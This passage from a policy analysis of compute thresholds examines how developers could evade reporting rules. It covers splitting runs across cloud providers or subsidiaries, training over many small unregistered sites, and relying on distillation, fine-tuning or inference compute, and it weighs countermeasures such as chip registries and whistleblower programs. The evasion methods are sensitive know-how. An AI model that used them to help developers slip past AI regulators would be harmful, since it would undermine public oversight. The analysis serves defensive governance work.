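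Seferis and Fist conclude that, under their assumptions, their method would catch all three kinds of evasion except when parts of a training run train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. They base this conclusion on analysis, with no experiments or error rates, so "likely feasible" describes the method's logic better than its performance in a working cloud.

Several trends could make a cloud provider's records less useful for detecting large training runs. Developers might learn to train parts of a frontier model separately and combine them at the end, which would remove the network traffic that identifies such a run. Algorithms are also improving by an estimated factor of about three each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now might take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A regulator could lower its limits to match, but the rate limit would then fall from about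 2,700 H100s to 300, and many more customers would need inspection. Finally, someone who downloads a powerful open model can remove its safeguards using far less compute than any of these limits.

### Rules that count only FLOP

RAND, a US research organization, has used game theory to study how well compute thresholds detect AI training. The study discusses BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained on about 366 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the training. About forty jobs of 10²² FLOP would add up to the same total, and each would use a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP at which European guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose.

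A developer might split a training run to avoid the cost of declaring it. Suppose, using invented figures, that declaring the run would cost $5 million in delays and paperwork, while splitting it would cost $1 million. If the regulator looks only at the FLOP of each job, splitting saves $4 million with almost no risk. If joined records gave the regulator a 50% chance of discovering the split, and the fine were $20 million, splitting would cost $11 million on average, so the developer would do better to declare.

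According to Ansari, the RAND study points to signals other than FLOP, such as power use and the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-and-add operations. That share helps identify AI work. BLOOM's training drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. RAND also notes that know-your-customer checks don't depend on a compute threshold, since they are meant to reveal who the user is and what the user intends.

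These findings don't contradict Seferis and Fist, whose method also uses much more than FLOP. The two studies do concern very different scales, though. Fewer than ten companies may be able to host a frontier run, but many more could supply the 150 kilowatts that BLOOM needed. The rate limit also becomes much less selective as the threshold falls:

| Legal threshold (FLOP) | Rate that reaches it in three years (FLOP per second) | H100s at 40% of peak |
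|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1.06 × 10¹⁸ | about 2,700 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.06 × 10¹⁷ | about 270 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10¹⁶ | about 27 |
| 10²³ | 1.06 × 10¹⁵ | about 3 |

A regulator could reasonably question everyone who rents 2,700 H100s, but not everyone who rents three. Seferis and Fist's optimism is therefore justified only for very large runs, and training a model the size of BLOOM could go undetected even if every provider shared its records.

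### One run at two providers

Suppose again that providers must report any customer whose training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer needs 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and splits the run equally between two providers, using a different subsidiary at each. If the chips averaged 40% of peak speed, the records might look like this.

| | First provider | Second provider | Both records joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Alder Ltd. | Birch Ltd. | Same parent company |
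| Period | March 1 to April 28 | April 30 to June 27 | Nearly four months |
| H100s | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 at a time |
| Chip-hours | 5.6 million | 5.6 million | 11.2 million |
| Estimated compute | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Large transfer | 1.3 terabytes out on the last day | 1.3 terabytes in on the first day | Same size, two days apart |

A regulator who sees only the first provider's record learns that a company called Alder used a lot of compute but stayed 20% below the threshold, so nothing is reportable under a rule that counts only FLOP. Seferis and Fist's rate limit would flag Alder on the first day, since it has about 15 times the 270 chips in the table. But the limit would also flag every other customer with a few hundred chips, and the regulator would have no reason to single out Alder.

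The second provider's record shows another company with the same total. The large file that arrived on the first day could equally be a partly trained model or a dataset.

The total across the combined records is well above the threshold. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed utilization, because the total would stay above 10²⁵ as long as the chips averaged more than about 25% of peak. The shared parent, the consecutive dates and the matching transfers all suggest a single run.

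A cloud provider's records might show that a company's subsidiaries shared a file and carried out training runs that together exceeded a compute threshold. Those records wouldn't prove that the subsidiaries trained a single model. The parent company could reply that they trained two separate models, each below the threshold, and that the file was a shared dataset. To check this, the regulator would have to ask for both models or their training logs, but it would know from the records whom to ask and about which dates.

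The comparison depends most on the line that names the parent company. Seferis and Fist's software starts from a customer's identity and collects that customer's jobs, so it would treat Alder and Birch as separate customers unless both providers had traced them to the same owner. If the developer had used an unrelated company as a front, only the dates and the transfer would connect the records. Many customers move files of that size, so a search on those two clues alone would probably return many coincidental matches.

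### Who could join the records?

The providers could exchange records, but they are competitors. Some also develop AI, and they might learn from an exchange how much compute a rival developer was renting elsewhere. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing details of training runs could raise antitrust problems, and Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may lawfully share.

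A regulator could collect the records instead. That would keep them away from competitors, but it would create a single database showing what every large developer was doing. Such a database would be as tempting a target as a central staff register. The regulator could limit the damage from a breach by collecting only customer identity, chip-hours, dates and traffic totals for jobs above a certain size, while the providers kept the detailed readings in case they were requested later.

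Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers. For this to work, every provider would have to give the same customer the same identifier, which again means tracing ownership. The identifiers would also give the largest developers little anonymity. If only a handful of companies rent 50,000 chips at a time, anyone who follows the industry could guess which company each identifier belongs to.

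False alarms further reduce confidentiality, because each one exposes a lawful customer's business to questions. A corporate group with two unrelated AI projects would look much like Alder and Birch, and a university whose departments rent chips separately might look like a developer dividing its work. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, arguing that few companies can afford frontier training. That is probably fair at a threshold of 10²⁶. At lower thresholds, the regulator would need another reason for suspicion before opening an inquiry, such as a false declaration or an owner the customer had tried to conceal.

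Joining records across borders is harder still. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Records about companies face fewer restrictions than records about individuals, but identity checks collect both. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report a foreign customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would pass on some of the information under an agreement. A developer could avoid this by renting half its chips in a country outside the agreement, and the regulator would then have only one record, showing 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

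## Could training spread over many small sites go unrecorded?

A developer that rents chips leaves invoices with every provider. If it instead buys its own chips and spreads them over many small buildings, there are no rental invoices, and each site may be too small to appear on any register. Whether it could train a large model this way depends on how well chips can work together over ordinary internet connections.

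### Working apart and merging the results

The simplest way to split a training run across many chips is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and different data to process. At each step, every copy produces a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The chips average these lists, and every copy applies the average before the next step begins. The list has an entry for each parameter, so training a large model may require moving terabytes at every step. Data centers handle this by linking their servers at 400 gigabits a second or more.

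Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs roughly 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

Researchers have reduced this traffic in two main ways. One is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps before the sites merge their results. In its inventors' tests, sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. The other way is to send less data each time, by rounding the numbers and leaving out the smallest changes. Each site stores what it left out and adds it to a later message.

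The training of Covenant-72B, a language model published in March 2026, used both. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value took 14 bits, including its position in the list, instead of the usual 32. This made each message about 146 times smaller (4,096/64 × 32/14), reducing it from about 290 gigabytes to 2 for a model with 72 billion parameters. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data.

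Some developers also split the model itself, so that no machine has to hold all of it. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favor of such training, Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of mixed processors, some of them in gaming computers. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines did this for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 model.

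### The largest runs so far

According to its developers, Covenant-72B is the largest model trained over the internet. It has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is almost five times the level at which European guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, but about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Covenant-72B's performance was respectable by the standards of older models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would produce.

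In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs spread over many sites used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, they would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because independent groups would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak speed, it could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

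None of this shows that anyone can train a large model secretly. The Covenant-72B team coordinated its run through a public blockchain, and participants uploaded their changes to storage that everyone in the network could find. But anyone could join without approval, so the organizers would have had trouble compiling a reliable list of participants.

Large companies also split training runs between sites, but those sites are easy to find. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would use as much power as a city. A regulator might still have trouble adding up the compute used across them, which is why the US remote-access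 rule counts linked data centers together.

### Can only a few data centers do it?

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to get a regulator's approval before training and again before release. It calls undeclared training "perhaps the least concerning" of the several ways it considers that a company might cheat. It argues that only a few data centers can train a frontier model, and that the law already required them to report their location and capacity. Know-your-customer checks would prevent a developer from secretly splitting a run between cloud companies, and auditors could visit the large sites. It therefore classes the problem as "shallow", meaning readily solvable.

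The argument relied on a reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The rest of it still holds for a run that needs a large data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) points out that newer methods make it easier to divide a run between providers. If the developer owns the small sites, there may be no provider to check and no large site to audit.

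According to Ansari, a researcher named Mueller goes much further, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the field and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Epoch AI's figures on how hard it is to gather chips give reason to doubt that frontier training runs will become undetectable that soon.

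### How much work is lost

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tries to measure how far a determined developer could get. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty on superintelligence. Rahman assumes a well-funded developer whose sites each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the limit above which the treaty requires registration. The sites have 100-megabit internet connections, and the developer has up to 740 days to finish while the regulator searches for the sites with satellite images, power and water data, internet monitoring and inspections.

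The results come from a simulator, which discounts the operations performed by an efficiency factor, η (eta):

useful compute = operations performed × η

η = η(merging) × η(compression) × η(copies) × η(splitting)

Each factor is a fraction between 0 and 1. The loss from merging only occasionally, 1 − η(merging), is modeled as α log₁₀ *H*, where *H* is the number of steps between merges and α is a coefficient that shrinks as AI models get larger. For an AI model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps wastes about 8.5% of the compute. Compression wastes only about 1%, judging by Covenant-72B.

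Most of the loss usually comes from using many copies of the model. Copies that train on different data can arrive at different good solutions, and the average of two such solutions may be worse than either. In Rahman's scenarios, this factor ranges from 0.90 to 0.15. The splitting factor applies only when several sites share one copy of the model, because those sites must compress the intermediate results they pass to each other.

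A further discount accounts for the limited memory at each site, which restricts the size of the model. A developer with a large compute budget therefore trains a small model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman estimates how much compute a single data center would need to produce an equally good model of a more efficient size. The table gives the cheapest network the simulator found for each target.

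| Target, in useful FLOP | Sites | Efficiency (η) | Compute for an equally good model in one data center | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
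| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Efficiency recovers in the last two rows because pairs of sites share each copy of the model and merge more often.

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶ without any site large enough to register. This holds for the FLOP count, but the models would be less capable than those totals suggest. The network of 4,706 sites would produce a model that one data center could match with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4. Matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data center would take between 101 and 625 sites, not 34.

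Rahman considers the discount for small models too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But the largest scenario is not a moderate case, since its ratio of data to parameters is 51 times the efficient one. It would also need tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text, more than open-web developers have collected.

The larger scenarios are also far from anything researchers have tested. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. Epoch AI makes a simpler extrapolation from some of the same research, in which going from one site to eight requires 1.5 times as much compute. Continuing that pattern would give an efficiency of about 50% at 34 sites and 28% at 625. Rahman's estimates are more cautious, at 37% and 15%, but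 within a factor of two of these.

The two-year deadline is probably the assumption most favorable to the developer. It comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

*T* = 1 / (*g*(hardware) + *g*(software) + *g*(investment))

Each *g* is a yearly growth rate. When chips, methods and budgets improve quickly, a run that starts later with better equipment overtakes a long one. At recent growth rates, *T* is only about four and a half months. Rahman gets a *T* of 740 days by assuming that a treaty has slowed growth in all three. A developer that had to finish in four and a half months would need more than five times as many sites to perform the same number of operations, and more still to cover the extra losses. So the cheap scenarios fit a world with a strict treaty better than one with today's reporting laws.

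Reaching 10²⁵ useful FLOP across many small sites costs about three times as much as in one data center, or about $20 million more. A company would hardly pay that to avoid filing a form with the European Commission, but it might if it would otherwise be barred from training the model.

### What disappears at a small site

Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts. The EU's energy database starts at 500 kilowatts, so a site would have to be 25 times larger to appear in it. A satellite image would show an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues think a regulator could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Looking for patterns of training in power readings doesn't help here, because it requires a meter at a site the regulator already knows about.

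Internet traffic is a poor way to detect this kind of training. In Rahman's scenarios, a site uses less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American connection uploads at 57 and downloads at 310. Encryption hides the content, and the timing of transfers isn't a dependable clue. Kryś and colleagues note that the sites training INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model, merged their work only every 38 minutes, and that developers can vary the interval.

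Slower connections would make such training much harder for the developer. At 10 megabits a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would require 3,082 sites and cost $2.8 billion. But because the sites could be anywhere, a government would have to limit everyone to that speed, which Rahman rejects as politically unacceptable.

### The 16-chip limit and the memory limit

The draft treaty requires governments to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because very few individuals own so many chips, and partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They also wanted an unregistered cluster to take a long time to reach the treaty's training limits. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training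 runs are monitored, and two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which they are banned.

The treaty covers dispersed networks, because its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. The developer in Rahman's scenarios would therefore be breaking the registration rule as well as the training ban. But an inspector who visited one site would see a legal number of chips. Covenant-72B doesn't test this case, because its participants were expected to have at least eight B200s each. By the TPP measure, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to register under the treaty even if it had worked alone.

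The treaty's original definition measures a cluster only by its speed. Rahman objects that some chips have much more memory than others of similar speed, and memory determines the size of the model a site can hold. A site just under the limit could have 4,000 gigabytes, about three times as much as 16 H100s. Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. This would reduce the largest model that one unregistered site could train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the limit.

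According to Rahman, this change would force the developer to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about 50%. The memory limit therefore has a smaller effect on the number of sites needed to reach a FLOP threshold than on the number needed to match a model's quality. Adding 50% to $31 million gives $46 million, which at Rahman's prices pays for about 57 sites with 16 H100s each, or 1.7 times the original 34.

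The fivefold claim is about the number of sites needed to train an equally good model, and the study gives no worked example. Its larger scenarios suggest that the figure is a little high. In the table, 625 sites with large memories match a data center run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while 2,880 sites within the memory limit match one of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second group has 4.6 times as many sites but trains a better model, so matching the first group's model should take fewer than 2,880 sites.

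### How many sites would an inspector have to find?

A regulator can estimate the size of a hidden network without a simulator. At 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, a site with 16 H100s performs this much work in a year:

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one year therefore takes at least 50 such sites. The last two columns of the table are based on invented rates of 0.1% and 1% for each site's chance of discovery during the year, and on the assumption that discoveries are independent.

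| Operations in one year | Sites | H100s | Power | Chance that someone finds at least one, at 0.1% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5 | 80 | 0.1 megawatts | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | 800 | 1 megawatt | 5% | 39% |
| 10²⁶ | 500 | 8,000 | 10 megawatts | 39% | 99% |

These are minimum numbers of sites, because a legal threshold counts every operation, including the wasted ones. If the developer wanted 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work, it would need about 190 sites at the 26% efficiency of Rahman's 101-site network. Rahman's figure for that target is 34, because those sites run for two years and use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed. Each of them performs about 8 × 10²³ operations, so 13 sites would cross the legal threshold, and the other 21 make up for the wasted operations.

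Random visits to buildings would be close to useless. If a country had a million buildings that could house such a site and inspectors visited a thousand a year, each site would have the 0.1% chance in the table. So inspectors need a lead, and a larger network gives them more chances to get one.

### Purchases and people

The 500-site network needs 8,000 H100s, which would cost about $250 million at the treaty drafters' price, excluding other equipment. It also needs hundreds of leases, electricity accounts and internet contracts. Rahman expects spending on this scale to attract attention and compares it to structuring in banking, which investigators know how to detect. A chip registry would help, because a dispersed network wastes compute and so needs more chips than a data center.

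The purchases are still tiny compared with the market. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. A registry that omitted 1% of them would leave 157,000 unaccounted for, nearly 20 times what the 500 sites need.

Somebody also has to install and repair the machines. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a network of 8,000 chips would have about 1,400 failures a year, or nearly four a day, spread across the country. A small crew can handle this in a data center, but a dispersed network needs people who travel or a technician near every site.

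This is why Rahman rates whistleblower programs highly as a measure against private developers. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip-export violations, and Rahman suggests similar rewards for reporting unauthorized training. The study rates the main countermeasures as follows.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
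|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

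If each of the 500 sites involved one person who knew that the work was undeclared, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the disclosure formula would give a 99% chance of at least one report. With 34 such people, the chance would be 29%. But a technician who replaces a broken part at one site may not know that the machine belongs to a larger project, and so would not count as one of these people.

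Finding one site also may not expose the others. The site could hold evidence that leads investigators to the rest of the network, but newer methods allow training to continue after some sites are lost. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

A network run by a government poses a harder problem. Rahman gives whistleblower programs a low rating against states because one country's program cannot easily reach insiders working for another government abroad.

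The reasoning is weakest for small networks. In Rahman's model, two sites are enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and seven are enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. A company with seven small offices would have few purchases to explain, and one trusted technician could look after them all.

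## How much significant development needs too little compute to be recorded?

A regulator can have trouble distinguishing a company that breaks the law by splitting a reportable training run among seven small offices from one whose whole project fits in one small office and may have nothing to report. In the invented example of a run divided between two subsidiaries, Alder's record showed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An honest company that trained a complete model with that much compute would leave much the same record. The regulator can expose Alder by finding the other half of its run. The honest company has no other compute for the regulator to find, so only a change in the law would bring its model under supervision.

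### Falling compute requirements

As training methods and data improve, a threshold fixed in FLOP exempts more capable models each year. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years until it has fallen tenfold is:

*t* = log 10 / log *r*

After that time, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, takes only 10²⁵.

The value of *r* is disputed. The usual figure is 3, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also uses. It is based on models released between 2012 and 2023 and mainly covers pre-training. Newer estimates are higher.

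*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' scores on many tests into one measure of ability, *C*, and relates it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much ability extra compute adds, and *b* the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers need e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute for the same ability. The study's central values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a factor of about 6. But *k* was estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family alone would give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

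*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls 60-fold. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

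Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars range from 1.1 to 300, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It warns that such estimates are often based on only a few models, and that developers may tune models to do well on the tests.

The last column of the table gives the formula's result if the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls fiftyfold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy fifty sites with 16 H100s each for a year, so after that fall a single site could train an equally capable model in the same time.

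| Yearly fall | Source of the figure | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until one site can replace fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older estimate, models of 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 11 months |

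Small groups may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the savings from better algorithms depend strongly on how much compute a developer uses. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress is available only to companies with large clusters. However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

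### Starting from somebody else's model

Better data can help a small group more than better algorithms, especially when a stronger model produces the data. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from a stronger "teacher" model, kept 97% of the teacher's ability with 3% as much training compute, according to Epoch AI. If the law counts the teacher's compute, a developer that leaves it out has filed a false report. But a developer that trained its model on output from a rival's unpublished model may not know how much compute the rival used.

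Further training of a downloaded model takes even less compute. It usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and the highest share that Heim and Koessler knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. At 1%, adapting a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in two months at 40% of peak speed. That is less than a thirtieth of the amount at which the group adapting the model would take on a developer's duties under European guidelines. Many models are available to adapt. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported that almost half of the known models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP had downloadable parameters.

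### Narrow models

AI tools for biology generally use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits these tools, because data quality matters more to their performance and few studies link their compute to their ability. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many developers.

President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations. By July 2024, analysts had estimated that one model met it. A laboratory with 16 H100s would need about six months to perform that many operations, so it could train a series of biological models below the threshold without having to report any of them.

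### Computing at the time of use

A finished model often gives better answers if its user uses more compute on each question. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many answers and pick the best. This extra compute does not add to the model's training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice do not account for it.

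The EU threshold has already missed a capable model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the threshold. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, points out that it still matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The poster adds that agents make the problem worse, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with its own long chain of reasoning. Over time, running a model can take far more compute than training it did.

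Only a large service is likely to use as much compute running a model as was used to train it. Running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, so DeepSeek-V3 would have to process 44 trillion tokens, three times its training data, to match its training compute. A company with millions of customers needs a visible data center for that, but a small group working on one hard problem doesn't need one. Ten thousand attempts of a million tokens each would take 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in under six days even at 10% of peak speed.

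Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that extra inference compute could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of those above it, but notes that the gains plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it, and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than an experimental result, that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with heavier use of inference.

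Counting the compute from a model's use toward the legal threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on what each user does with the model. Caparelli Piochi instead proposes that developers declare the most reasoning a model can do per request, test for dangerous abilities at that setting, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The declaration would work only where the provider controls the servers. Openly released models would come with a written disclosure instead, but a regulator couldn't learn from it what people did with downloaded copies.

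### Hooker's objection and a reply

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She writes that governments never justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also objects that thresholds direct attention to hypothetical future models, while models far below the thresholds already cause harm, for example by producing toxic text or leaking private data.

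Much of her evidence consists of examples of small models beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a threshold counts compute, not parameters. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens would use as much compute as training BLOOM did. The efficiency estimates above support her argument better because they compare models by compute.

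Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They defend the threshold as a first filter, used only to select models for closer examination. Evaluations of those models then determine what precautions they need. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and a cloud company can check it, but a model's abilities can't be estimated in advance or checked by a cloud company.

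Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose some time and money on an evaluation, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because those models aren't evaluated and nobody learns of the mistake. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that the link weakened faster than they expected, at least in the subjects where reasoning helps most.

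### Lowering the threshold

A regulator could lower the threshold, but the number of models it covers would grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* counted 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and its shares by country imply a total of at least 340 above 10²³. These figures count models, so the number of developers is a guess. If developers averaged three models each above 10²⁵ and two each above 10²³, lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP would raise the number of developers covered from about 10 to 170.

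The true increase would probably be larger, because small models are less likely to appear in a public database. A run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $70,000 based on Heim and Koessler's rough estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $160,000 based on DeepSeek's costs. Many university departments and startups could afford either amount. The two-month adaptation of DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below a threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

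### Letting the threshold move

Both the EU's AI Act and Biden's order allowed officials to update their thresholds. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as methods improve, so that it stays tied to the same level of ability, and reasons to raise it, so that it spares the growing number of smaller developers who can afford to cross it.

A compute threshold that tracked ability would be hard to set. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would fall in three years to 3.7 × 10²³ if methods became 3 times more efficient each year, or to 2.4 × 10²¹ if they became 16 times more efficient. The regulator would have to choose between thresholds about 150 times apart. Heim and Koessler advise against using "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better methods, because there is no standard way to measure it and the result is available only after training.

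The alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest models. Hooker would set it at a percentile of the models released each year and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, consider a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14–16 models a year, whereas a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered 103–306 models by the end of 2028.

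Tying the threshold to the size of the largest training runs would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but the threshold would rise about fourfold a year if those runs kept growing at their historical rate. After three years it would be 64 times higher, just as small groups were becoming able to do more with less compute.

### Regulating by research spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes attaching the duties to companies instead of models. Its sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Research budgets ordinarily include researchers' pay as well as compute, so a company that found a way to train with fewer chips would probably still be covered.

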